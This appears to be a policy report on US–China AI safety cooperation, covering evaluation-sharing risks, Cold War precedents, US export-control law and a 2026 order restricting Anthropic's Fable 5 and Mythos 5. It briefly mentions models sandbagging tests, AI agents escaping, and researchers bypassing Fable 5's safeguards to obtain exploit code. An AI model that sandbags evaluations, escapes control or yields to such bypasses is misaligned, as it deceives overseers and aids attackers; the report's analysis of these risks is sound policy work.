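Tests of biological and nuclear abilities are the hardest case in the framework. Bucknall and colleagues' simplest remedy is to leave those subjects out, but other analysts want to start with them. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* ranks chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats among the best topics on feasibility and value combined, because the two governments' interests generally align there. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that the governments discuss how to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. These recommendations don't contradict the framework, which rates only the risks, but they show that the safest subjects may not be the most useful.

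Each country could also keep its test questions secret and share only the results. A government might report that a model had crossed a danger threshold without explaining how it found out. The other government then couldn't tell whether the test was demanding enough, or whether the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could).

The two sides could instead compare how they test models without sharing the results. That would protect information about particular models but reveal the testing methods, including any good techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

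A more ambitious solution is a secure computing environment that holds one side's questions and the other side's model and releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments suggesting that this can keep test data private. Harack and colleagues similarly recommend making the testing infrastructure transparent while keeping the tests' content secret. But the model's owner has to accept questions it can't read, and both sides have to trust the hardware, the problem Cankaya and colleagues tried to avoid.

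### Should the talks avoid technical subjects?

A 2025 RAND commentary calls non-technical subjects the "safer bet", mainly because discussing them is unlikely to reveal the most sensitive technical details. Besides incident reporting and red lines, it suggests comparing risk management frameworks, such as those from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, and discussing how to run a safety institute. RAND admits that even these talks could make Chinese AI dependable enough for riskier uses.

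MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want specialists to exchange testing and mitigation methods, even for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Part of their proposal falls in the area where Bucknall and colleagues see a moderate risk of exposing secrets.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because much of what MacCarthy and Schonander call best practice is general enough to count as a protocol.

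Even officials who know little about AI can easily follow RAND's rule, but it would exclude verification research, which is highly technical but gives little away. The framework is a better guide for choosing individual projects, as long as each government has specialists who can judge the details.

### Example: a common incident form

The two governments would benefit from agreeing on a form for reporting AI incidents. In mid-November 2026, their planned notification system was still not working, and officials relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

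The table shows what the form might ask for.

| Information | Why the recipient needs it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the incident | To search its own records | Almost nothing |
| Foreign systems affected | To protect them | Which systems are vulnerable |
| Whether the AI is still running | To judge the urgency | How well the sender controls its AI |
| Developer and model | To recognise the model's activity | Possibly the existence of an unreleased model |
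| How the AI got out | To stop it happening again | A security flaw that others could exploit |
| Full logs and code | To investigate | How the developer builds and runs the model |

The form would not advance the global frontier, because it describes an event rather than a way to build AI. It would help the rival very little if it omitted logs and code. The risk of exposing secrets depends mostly on the fifth row, which a government could leave blank until the developer had repaired the flaw, unless the other country was in immediate danger. Sabotage is unlikely, although either side could send a false alarm or use a true report to find a weakened target.

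Designing the form is therefore low-risk, as the framework's rating for protocols suggests, but filling it in is riskier, so the two sides also need to agree when to use it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that they would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that closed a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A country might report research accidents freely but hesitate to report attacks, because a report could expose what its intelligence services knew about the attacker.

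### Example: a joint test for help with biological weapons

Suppose American and Chinese scientists want to know whether a model helps people build a biological weapon. They could run an uplift study, which compares volunteers who have the model's help with volunteers who don't. The volunteers might write plans for a laboratory procedure, and experts would mark them. If 12 of 40 volunteers produced a workable plan with the model's help and 6 of 40 did without it, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

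The final figure gives little away, but the work behind it could reveal a lot. Taking the four risks in turn:

- **Global frontier.** The study measures an ability and doesn't improve it. The risk is low unless the team invents better ways to draw knowledge out of the model.
- **Helping the rival.** The marking guide is the main danger, because a developer could train a model on it. The partners would also learn how well the tested model performs.
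- **Other secrets.** The guide would reflect what its authors know about such weapons, and even a mistake in it could show what one country's scientists don't know. This risk looks greater than the "moderate" that Bucknall and colleagues give to evaluations in general.
- **Sabotage.** Testers might need a model without its usual safeguards, which a participant could misuse. A participant could also argue for leaving out the most revealing questions so that a dangerous model passed.

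If the guide leaked, it could also help terrorists, so a joint study might endanger both countries even if both were honest. Some of the material might need an export licence as well.

In a safer version, the two countries would coordinate on the general design but run the tests separately. They would agree on how many volunteers to use, which harmless tasks could stand in for dangerous ones, and how much uplift should count as serious. Each country would then write its own questions, test its own models and report only whether the uplift was negligible, moderate or serious. Agreeing on the design is close to writing a protocol, and the most dangerous knowledge would stay in the country that holds it.

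But neither side could fully check the other's report. The Americans could compare China's results with their own tests of open Chinese models, while the Chinese would have to take more on trust.

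## What happened when rivals shared safety technology before?

Rivals have shared safety technology successfully when it was simple or stayed outside the weapon. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons, and in 1988 the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests. American exchanges with China went worse. In the 1990s, satellite companies that reviewed Chinese rocket crashes probably helped China fix its rockets, which have much in common with missiles. A programme between the two countries' nuclear laboratories then collapsed during a spying scandal, although nobody has shown that the programme leaked anything.

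### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. It protects a country against thieves and its own rogue officers. Other countries benefit too, because an unauthorised launch could start a war.

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. Nobody can show that the locks prevented a launch, so the case is better evidence that sharing can carry little risk than that it saves lives.

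China later asked for the same help. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought a Chinese request for PAL technology back to Washington. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Energy Department officials refused the request, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

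The legal argument looks weak in China's case. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping countries without nuclear weapons acquire them, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. The argument would have been stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The same worry is behind the "seatbelts and brakes" argument about AI.

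According to RAND, another reason the United States shared PALs with the Soviet Union but not with China or Pakistan is that American experts had a history of dealing with Soviet experts. The lack of such a history impeded sharing with the other two countries, even though circumstances tended to favour it. Hecker's account of China fits this only partly. Chinese physicists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and Agnew walked through the tunnels at Lop Nur and took rock samples home for his former colleagues to analyse. This contact between scientists was not enough to persuade the officials who had to approve the sharing.

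Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wrote with colleagues in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. They also concluded that Chinese weapons apparently lacked one-point safety. A weapon is one-point safe if an accidental explosion at any single point of its conventional explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. Engineers have to build this property into the warhead, so Americans could hardly have taught it without discussing warhead design.

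### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. It remained unratified for well over a decade because Washington and Moscow disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the solution, in which each country would explode a device at its own test site while both measured the yield there.

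The Americans wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a shaft a few yards from the hole that held the bomb, then estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet officials had objected that such close access might let the Americans spy on nuclear secrets, but they dropped the objection before the experiment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The two sides still had to find out whether the method was accurate, which they could do by trying it.

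Soviet technicians began working with American ones at the Nevada Test Site in April 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* called the site one of the most sensitive US defence facilities. The first test took place there on 17 August, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, on 14 September. Scientists from both countries were also to discuss the results of the two tests, according to an official statement in the Reagan Library (1988).

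That day the US government announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use, according to a second statement (Reagan Library, 1988). CORRTEX was the Americans' preferred method, so their claim alone is weak evidence. But the two sides then agreed on a verification protocol, and both legislatures approved the treaty. It was in force by 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

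The exchange was unusually even, because each country let the other's experts bring their own instruments to one of its tests. Both sides had to reveal how they measured an explosion and how big their own was, but the yield could be measured without either side explaining how its bomb worked.

### The Long March crashes

Chinese Long March rockets failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996 while carrying American-made satellites. Hughes had built the first two satellites and Space Systems/Loral the third. The 1996 rocket crashed near its launch site and killed people in a village. American satellite makers investigated all three failures, partly because the insurers of future launches wanted to know the causes.

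Reviewing a failed rocket launch is ordinary safety work, but it can also help improve missiles. Finding out why a rocket failed is a large part of making it reliable, and many of the parts that carry a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead.

After the 1996 crash, a Loral executive put together a review committee. It had four senior engineers from Loral, two from Hughes, one from the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, and several retired experts. A select committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, later reconstructed what happened:

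1. Chinese engineers met the reviewers in Palo Alto and Beijing. They presented details of the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which senses its movement so that it can steer, and their own explanation of the failure.
2. The reviewers objected that this explanation did not fully account for the data the rocket had sent back during its flight.
3. They recommended that the Chinese engineers test three possible causes, and their preliminary report went to China.
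4. The Chinese engineers ran the tests, ruled out their original explanation and traced the failure to a power amplifier in another part of the unit.

The Defense Department judged from the timing and the evidence that the reviewers had very likely led China to the true cause. The reviewers pointed out a flaw in the Chinese explanation and suggested what to test. As far as this sequence of events shows, they did not hand over an American design.

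The House committee unanimously approved its classified Cox Report at the end of 1998. The report concluded that China's acquisition of American technology over 20 years, through satellite launches and other means, had harmed US national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, at least three classified studies reportedly found that help with the 1996 crash had also done so. Hecker recalls the claim that China had gained "significant benefit" for the reliability of its launch vehicles and, by extension, for missile guidance.

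China's launch record fits the accusation but doesn't prove it. After the three failures, China reported 28 successful launches in a row. If one launch in ten had still been failing, the chance of such a run would have been about 5%, so the rockets had probably become more reliable. But Chinese engineers were also working on the rockets, and we can't tell from the record how long they would have taken to find the fault without help.

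China's government rejected the report. Hughes had blamed the 1995 failure on the fairing, the cover that protects the satellite during launch. China replied that its engineers already had mature experience in designing fairings, that they had not reinforced this one, and that later launches with the same type had succeeded. China had an interest in denying that it needed help, but if the reply is true, the Hughes review changed much less than the 1996 review did. The reply doesn't address the charge about the guidance unit.

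The companies paid settlements for their part in the affair, so nobody had to prove the damage in court. Loral announced a $20 million settlement in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to pay $32 million in early 2003. Hecker gives Loral's fine as $14 million, possibly because he leaves out part of the settlement. Lockheed Martin had settled with the State Department for $13 million in 2000.

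Official approval gave little protection. The Commerce Department had allowed Hughes to give China its findings on the 1995 failure, but Congress and the executive branch later investigated that review too. Congress also returned satellite export licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective March 1999.

### The nuclear laboratories

Chinese scientists visited American nuclear laboratories throughout the 1980s, and from 1984 some of them trained there in safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material. Contact with the people who designed China's weapons grew more slowly. In February 1994, leaders of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, toured the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

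Hecker went to China that year mainly because he worried about the security of its nuclear material. The Soviet Union had recently collapsed, and American laboratories were helping Russian ones guard their stocks. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". On a second trip, in October, he visited the weapons laboratory. He learned only later that the laboratory had carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur during the week of his visit.

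The Chinese wanted to cooperate on more subjects than the US government allowed. The Chinese hosts proposed eight, including lasers, computational physics and shock waves, as well as safeguards. They also showed particular interest in making nuclear weapons safer. Hecker was willing to start with basic science because he thought it built trust, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it. The Energy Department had already refused to let the Chinese visitors see the Nevada Test Site, although Americans had toured Lop Nur in 1990.

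Joint US-China projects began in 1997 and covered the protection of nuclear material, export control, energy and the environment, and technologies for monitoring sites and checking treaty compliance. The most important event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where American and Chinese specialists showed Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and accounting in a single system for guarding nuclear material.

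A scandal with a different origin ended the programme. In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information on the W-88, an American submarine-launched warhead, and some information on six others. Energy Department investigators suspected a leak from the weapons laboratories. The Cox committee, which had begun by investigating satellites, took up the case in October 1998 and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

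In March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. The government dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, and held him in solitary confinement, but never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper admitted in September 2000 that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker thinks Lee's security violations were egregious, but writes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

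Scholars at Stanford University found that the Cox Report got some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions. They complained that readers couldn't tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which advised the director of central intelligence, was more careful. In April 1999 it concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons development by letting it "focus down critical paths". But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no resulting change yet in the weapons China had deployed.

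The accusation of spying was therefore partly right, but the laboratory programme is an unlikely source because the informant came forward in 1995, two years before the first joint project. Earlier visits by Chinese scientists are harder to rule out on dates alone. The Jeremiah panel urged the government to assess the value of laboratory contacts for safety and non-proliferation rather than simply abandon them. Congress and the administration ignored this advice, according to Hecker, and China broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

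### Failed attempts to start again

By late 2003, relations between the two countries had improved and scientists on both sides wanted to resume work. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wrote to China offering to do so. General Qian Shaojun, his counterpart, replied that a new letter must state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced too many officials that the United States could not have benefited.

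Qian had a personal reason to insist. Many people in China had believed the report's claim that the country's weapons pioneers owed their success to theft, and Chinese scientists told Hecker that even some of the pioneers' families and friends did. Neither Bush's administration nor Barack Obama's put the two conditions in writing, so the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

Narrower work with Chinese civilian bodies did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese experts on nuclear and radiological terrorism, among other subjects, from 2014 to 2020. The two governments also opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016.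 Official engagement has since stopped, but an unofficial dialogue met at the centre in July 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), which helped host it.

Hecker believes that cooperation made China a more responsible nuclear power, and he saw practices at its civilian sites improve dramatically over about 40 visits. He helped to create the programme, so he is not a neutral judge, and he acknowledges that China's work with the International Atomic Energy Agency was also essential. He does not know how much the Chinese military adopted, because the Americans lost their contacts there. Only about 100 of the weapons laboratory's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects, so a programme limited to those subjects could reach very few of them.

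Cutting off the exchanges didn't isolate Chinese weapons scientists either. Russian specialists had visited the Chinese scientists' laboratory in 1993 to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind useful in weapons development. That work was much closer to bomb design than anything in the American programme.

### A ban in law

The laboratory programme depended on officials' willingness to continue it. Congress went further with space cooperation, restricting it by law. The Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, has been in force since 2011. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on joining or coordinating any bilateral activity with China or a Chinese-owned company, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*.

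Since the 2012 budget, Congress has let NASA or the White House science office go ahead with an otherwise banned activity if it certifies that there is no risk of passing China technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security. A bilateral system for warning of collisions in orbit might qualify, but a joint rocket engine almost certainly would not. The ban covers only bilateral work, so it does not prevent meetings with several countries. It also matters outside space policy, because the White House office advises the president on science, including AI. That office would have to certify that a joint AI safety project with China posed no such risk before spending money on it.

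Almost 15 years after the amendment passed, officials at a debate in Washington were still arguing about whether to repeal it. A president can restart talks within weeks, as Trump did with AI in 2026, but only Congress can repeal a spending ban, and its members may see little to gain from a vote that opponents could describe as helping China.

### How well do these cases fit AI?

Some AI safety work can be separated from dangerous knowledge as easily as a PAL could, but much of it is harder to separate. The table matches each of four possible exchanges with the closest earlier case.

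| Possible AI exchange | Closest earlier case | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| A simple way to shut down a runaway agent | PALs | The method may depend on how the developer runs its agents |
| Research on checking each other's claims | Joint Verification Experiment | A model's abilities have no agreed unit of measurement |
| A joint investigation of an AI accident | Long March reviews | The Chinese model's weights may already be public |
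| Regular meetings between government testers | Laboratory exchanges | Companies hold most of the important knowledge |

A warning that an agent has escaped is even simpler to share than a PAL, since it need not include any technology. A device that records traffic outside a data centre's chips resembles the CORRTEX cable, which lay outside the bomb. But many safeguards are more like one-point safety, because developers build them into the model through training. A full explanation of such a safeguard would reveal much of what a rival wants to know about training.

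The Long March case is the best argument for keeping an incident channel narrow. Suppose a Chinese AI agent accidentally attacks a foreign hospital. An American warning to Beijing would reveal little. But if American engineers then helped find out why the agent misread its instructions, they might make the next version a better product and a better military tool. Like the rocket reviewers, they could do this without sharing any code, by saying which explanation is wrong and what to test next. Some investigations would still be worth the risk, but officials should decide which ones before the engineers meet.

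In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, scientists could compare two measurements of the same explosion. AI testers have no such shared measure. A model may also perform worse in a test than it is able to, whereas measuring a bomb's yield doesn't change it. Joint research on AI verification would therefore have to start with agreement on what to measure, which the 1988 experiment already had.

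American and Chinese AI researchers publish together far more than nuclear scientists ever did, and they meet in unofficial dialogues. But the people who ran the nuclear exchanges worked for government laboratories and had long training in what not to disclose. Much of the sensitive knowledge about AI belongs to companies. Some may have commercial reasons to disclose too much, as Loral did when it needed to know whether Chinese rockets were safe for its satellites, and others may refuse to take part.

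The US and China also seem closer in AI than they were in nuclear technology. Hecker says that Americans dealt with Russian nuclear scientists as peers, whereas the Chinese lagged behind and had more to learn. The gap in AI is probably a matter of months, so American testers could expect to learn more from their Chinese counterparts than American nuclear laboratories did in the 1990s. However, a small leak could also matter more in a closer race.

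An AI exchange would be at least as exposed to scandal as the laboratory programme was. The United States accused six Chinese companies of copying its models in the same month that it agreed to an AI dialogue, and so far the dialogue has survived. A stronger accusation might end it, even if nothing had leaked through the talks. The dispute over General Qian's letter suggests that the two governments could help protect an exchange by stating in writing at the start that the work is legal and what each side expects to gain, and by keeping a record of everything they share. Investigators could then check these documents when the next accusation came.

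## What do US export controls let a joint safety project share?

US export law lets American researchers share published safety work with anyone in China, even a university on the Entity List. They can usually share unpublished work that they intend to publish. The law is stricter about material that has to stay secret to be useful, such as the questions in a cyberattack test. It is unclear whether an American company exports anything when it lets a foreign tester use a closed model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that treated such access as an export, then withdrew it 18 days later.

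The rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A researcher can work through them as a series of questions:

1. Do the regulations apply to the material at all?
2. If so, does the Commerce Control List name it? Material that the regulations cover but the list doesn't name belongs to a residual category called EAR99.
3. Who will receive it, and for what purpose?
4. Does that combination of material, recipient and purpose require a licence?

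Many conversations don't need to be checked against the Control List. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, advises that the regulations don't cover non-technical collaboration such as event planning, because it involves no software or technology. Officials could probably discuss red lines, or agree whom to call in an emergency, on the same basis.

### Published work and fundamental research

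As of August 2026, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, treats unclassified technology or software as "published" once the public can get it and share it without restriction. Posting it on an open website is enough. On a plain reading, this definition covers the weights of any open model.

The definition also covers some work that isn't public yet. A researcher can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author, a journal's reviewers or people doing fundamental research, provided she intends it to become public if a journal or conference accepts it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that research meant for publication needs no licence even if no journal accepts it.

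Encryption is an exception, because some published encryption software stays under the regulations unless its source code meets further conditions. The Linux Foundation says open-source projects may have to take an extra step if they use non-standard cryptography. Many tools for verifying AI agreements depend on cryptography, so a team building them should check early whether these requirements apply.

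Fundamental research has its own exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines it as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The exclusion covers the results of the research but not its inputs, so if an American company lends a joint team its unreleased model weights, the team can take its findings to Beijing but may not be able to take the weights.

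Restrictions on publication can end the exclusion. A sponsor may read a paper before publication to protect a patent or check that it doesn't accidentally reveal the sponsor's confidential information. But if the sponsor can also block findings that would help attackers, the researchers are no longer free to publish, and their results come under the regulations until the restriction ends. Researchers who voluntarily submit their work to US government review keep the exclusion, though, if they release the work in line with that review.

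These exclusions work well for ordinary science but badly for dangerous test material. Developers can train models on a cyberattack test, so its creators have good reason to show it only to a few people they trust. Restricting access in this way brings the test under the regulations. An American team could, without a licence, post an unclassified test online for everyone, including China's army, but could need a licence to send the same test in confidence to a single university on the Entity List.

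Universities often restrict collaboration more than the law requires. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover collaborations with listed parties. The regulation doesn't make that exception for research results. The university's caution is understandable, though, because collaboration also involves equipment and unpublished know-how, which the exclusion may not protect.

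### What the material is and who receives it

Most safety methods that come under the regulations probably belong in EAR99, because the Commerce Control List has no entry for AI safety research. Some test material is more sensitive. Since 2022 the list has covered certain technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets round a computer's defences. This control excludes exchanges needed to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, which should help anyone sending a warning about a runaway agent. The list also covers technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, so a guide to scoring a model's answers about biological weapons could need a licence.

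An ordinary Chinese university can generally receive EAR99 material without a licence. If the recipient is on the Entity List, however, even EAR99 hardware, software and technology require one, according to the law firm alert *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*. Commerce added Z.AI to the list in January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. An American would therefore need a licence to send the academy even a harmless test, unless she intended to publish the test. The list restricts only what Americans send, so they can still download Z.AI's models.

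Further rules require a licence to supply specified items to China's armed forces and the companies that support them. Supplying Chinese military intelligence requires a licence for any item subject to the regulations, including EAR99 items.

The deemed export rule quoted in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* classifies a foreign person by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A scientist born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. If she became a permanent resident of the United States, the rule would not apply to her.

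Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* lists the ways technology can be released to a foreign person. They may inspect something that reveals it, or someone may explain it to them aloud or in writing, so a talk at a whiteboard can count as a release. But sharing technology with a Chinese doctoral student in Boston requires a licence only if exporting it to China would, so most unpublished safety work can be shared with the student without one.

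### Model weights after the 2025 rule

The government does not currently enforce any control aimed specifically at model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some weights on the control list, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The effect today is the same either way, but an administration could revive an unenforced rule more quickly than a repealed one.

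Closed weights are unpublished and are probably "technology" in the legal sense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export control. Sending them to a listed laboratory would therefore need a licence. Sending them to an unlisted university might not, which is surprising because they may be an American company's most valuable asset. No company is likely to try it, partly because Commerce could impose a licence requirement almost immediately.

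### Help for weapons programmes and nuclear secrets

Some limits apply to what Americans do, even if nothing they send comes under the regulations. Under section 744.6, US citizens, residents and companies need a licence to support certain activities abroad, including work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and work for Chinese military intelligence. "Support" includes services that they know may assist the work. An American engineer who helped a Chinese military intelligence unit make its AI more dependable would need a licence even if she used only published methods. The State Department's arms regulations separately restrict help with weapons, and US policy is to refuse licences for such help to China.

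The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never saw a classified document. The exclusions for published work and fundamental research don't apply, because they belong to a different body of law. A joint US-China test of nuclear weapons knowledge is therefore close to impossible if the questions are realistic.

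Courts have never settled how far the government can go in suppressing such information when private people work it out themselves. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. Nobody has tested how the act applies to an answer a model writes.

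### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

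Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the world.

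Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown:

- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export control expert in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

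The stated reason was therefore that Chinese, Russian or other military intelligence users might get hold of the models. A report from Amazon researchers prompted the letter. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, as Rozenshtein reports. Anthropic called the findings minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that, in the company's tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, Chinese military intelligence could have got everything in the Amazon report from a Chinese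 model.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked for the technical evidence and whether Commerce had tested other models, including open ones, against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review and said the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

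### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to be shared without a licence with a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He wrote in his letter that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

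The US legally lifted its export restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in full. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that nobody needs a licence any longer to export either model, which expressly includes deemed exports. Some accounts suggest that Mythos 5 stayed restricted, and S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal, probably because few people could use Mythos 5 in practice. Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. The model had been a limited release from the start.

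In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no hearing or appeal.

### Is using a model an export?

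Earlier Commerce Department guidance suggests that using an AI model remotely is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website in June 2026, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights. In January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote use, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

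Commerce could reply that answering a Chinese company's questions may amount to handing over the technology, because of distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unpersuasive and compares it with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, but the deemed-export rule still does not cover finished programs.

Rozenshtein raises a more promising argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer might count as technology if it explained how to build a cyberweapon. That would justify controls on dangerous answers. It would less clearly justify cutting off a foreign user who wanted help with a spreadsheet, unless the model's safeguards were so weak that any user could get the dangerous answers.

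A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the order, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to rule. Commerce has not abandoned its reading of the law. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### What the order means for foreign researchers

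The people who find and fix a model's weaknesses are often foreign nationals. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could keep some of Anthropic's researchers from repairing the problem that worried the government. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, and an order covering "any foreign national" would have shut out its British staff too. Testing software can send requests to a model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace such connections, because a foreign employee might unknowingly use a restricted model through them.

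Foreign testers now need no licence to use either model, but a study that depends on a closed American model could lose access to it within hours. Researchers planning a long international project therefore have a reason to prefer open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, because nobody can switch them off.

The episode may also make companies more careful about outside testing, because a commercial product came off the market over an ordinary safety finding, a flaw in a safeguard. An American developer might now hesitate to invite foreign scientists, particularly Chinese ones, to look for such flaws.

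### Example: a joint study of cyberattacks

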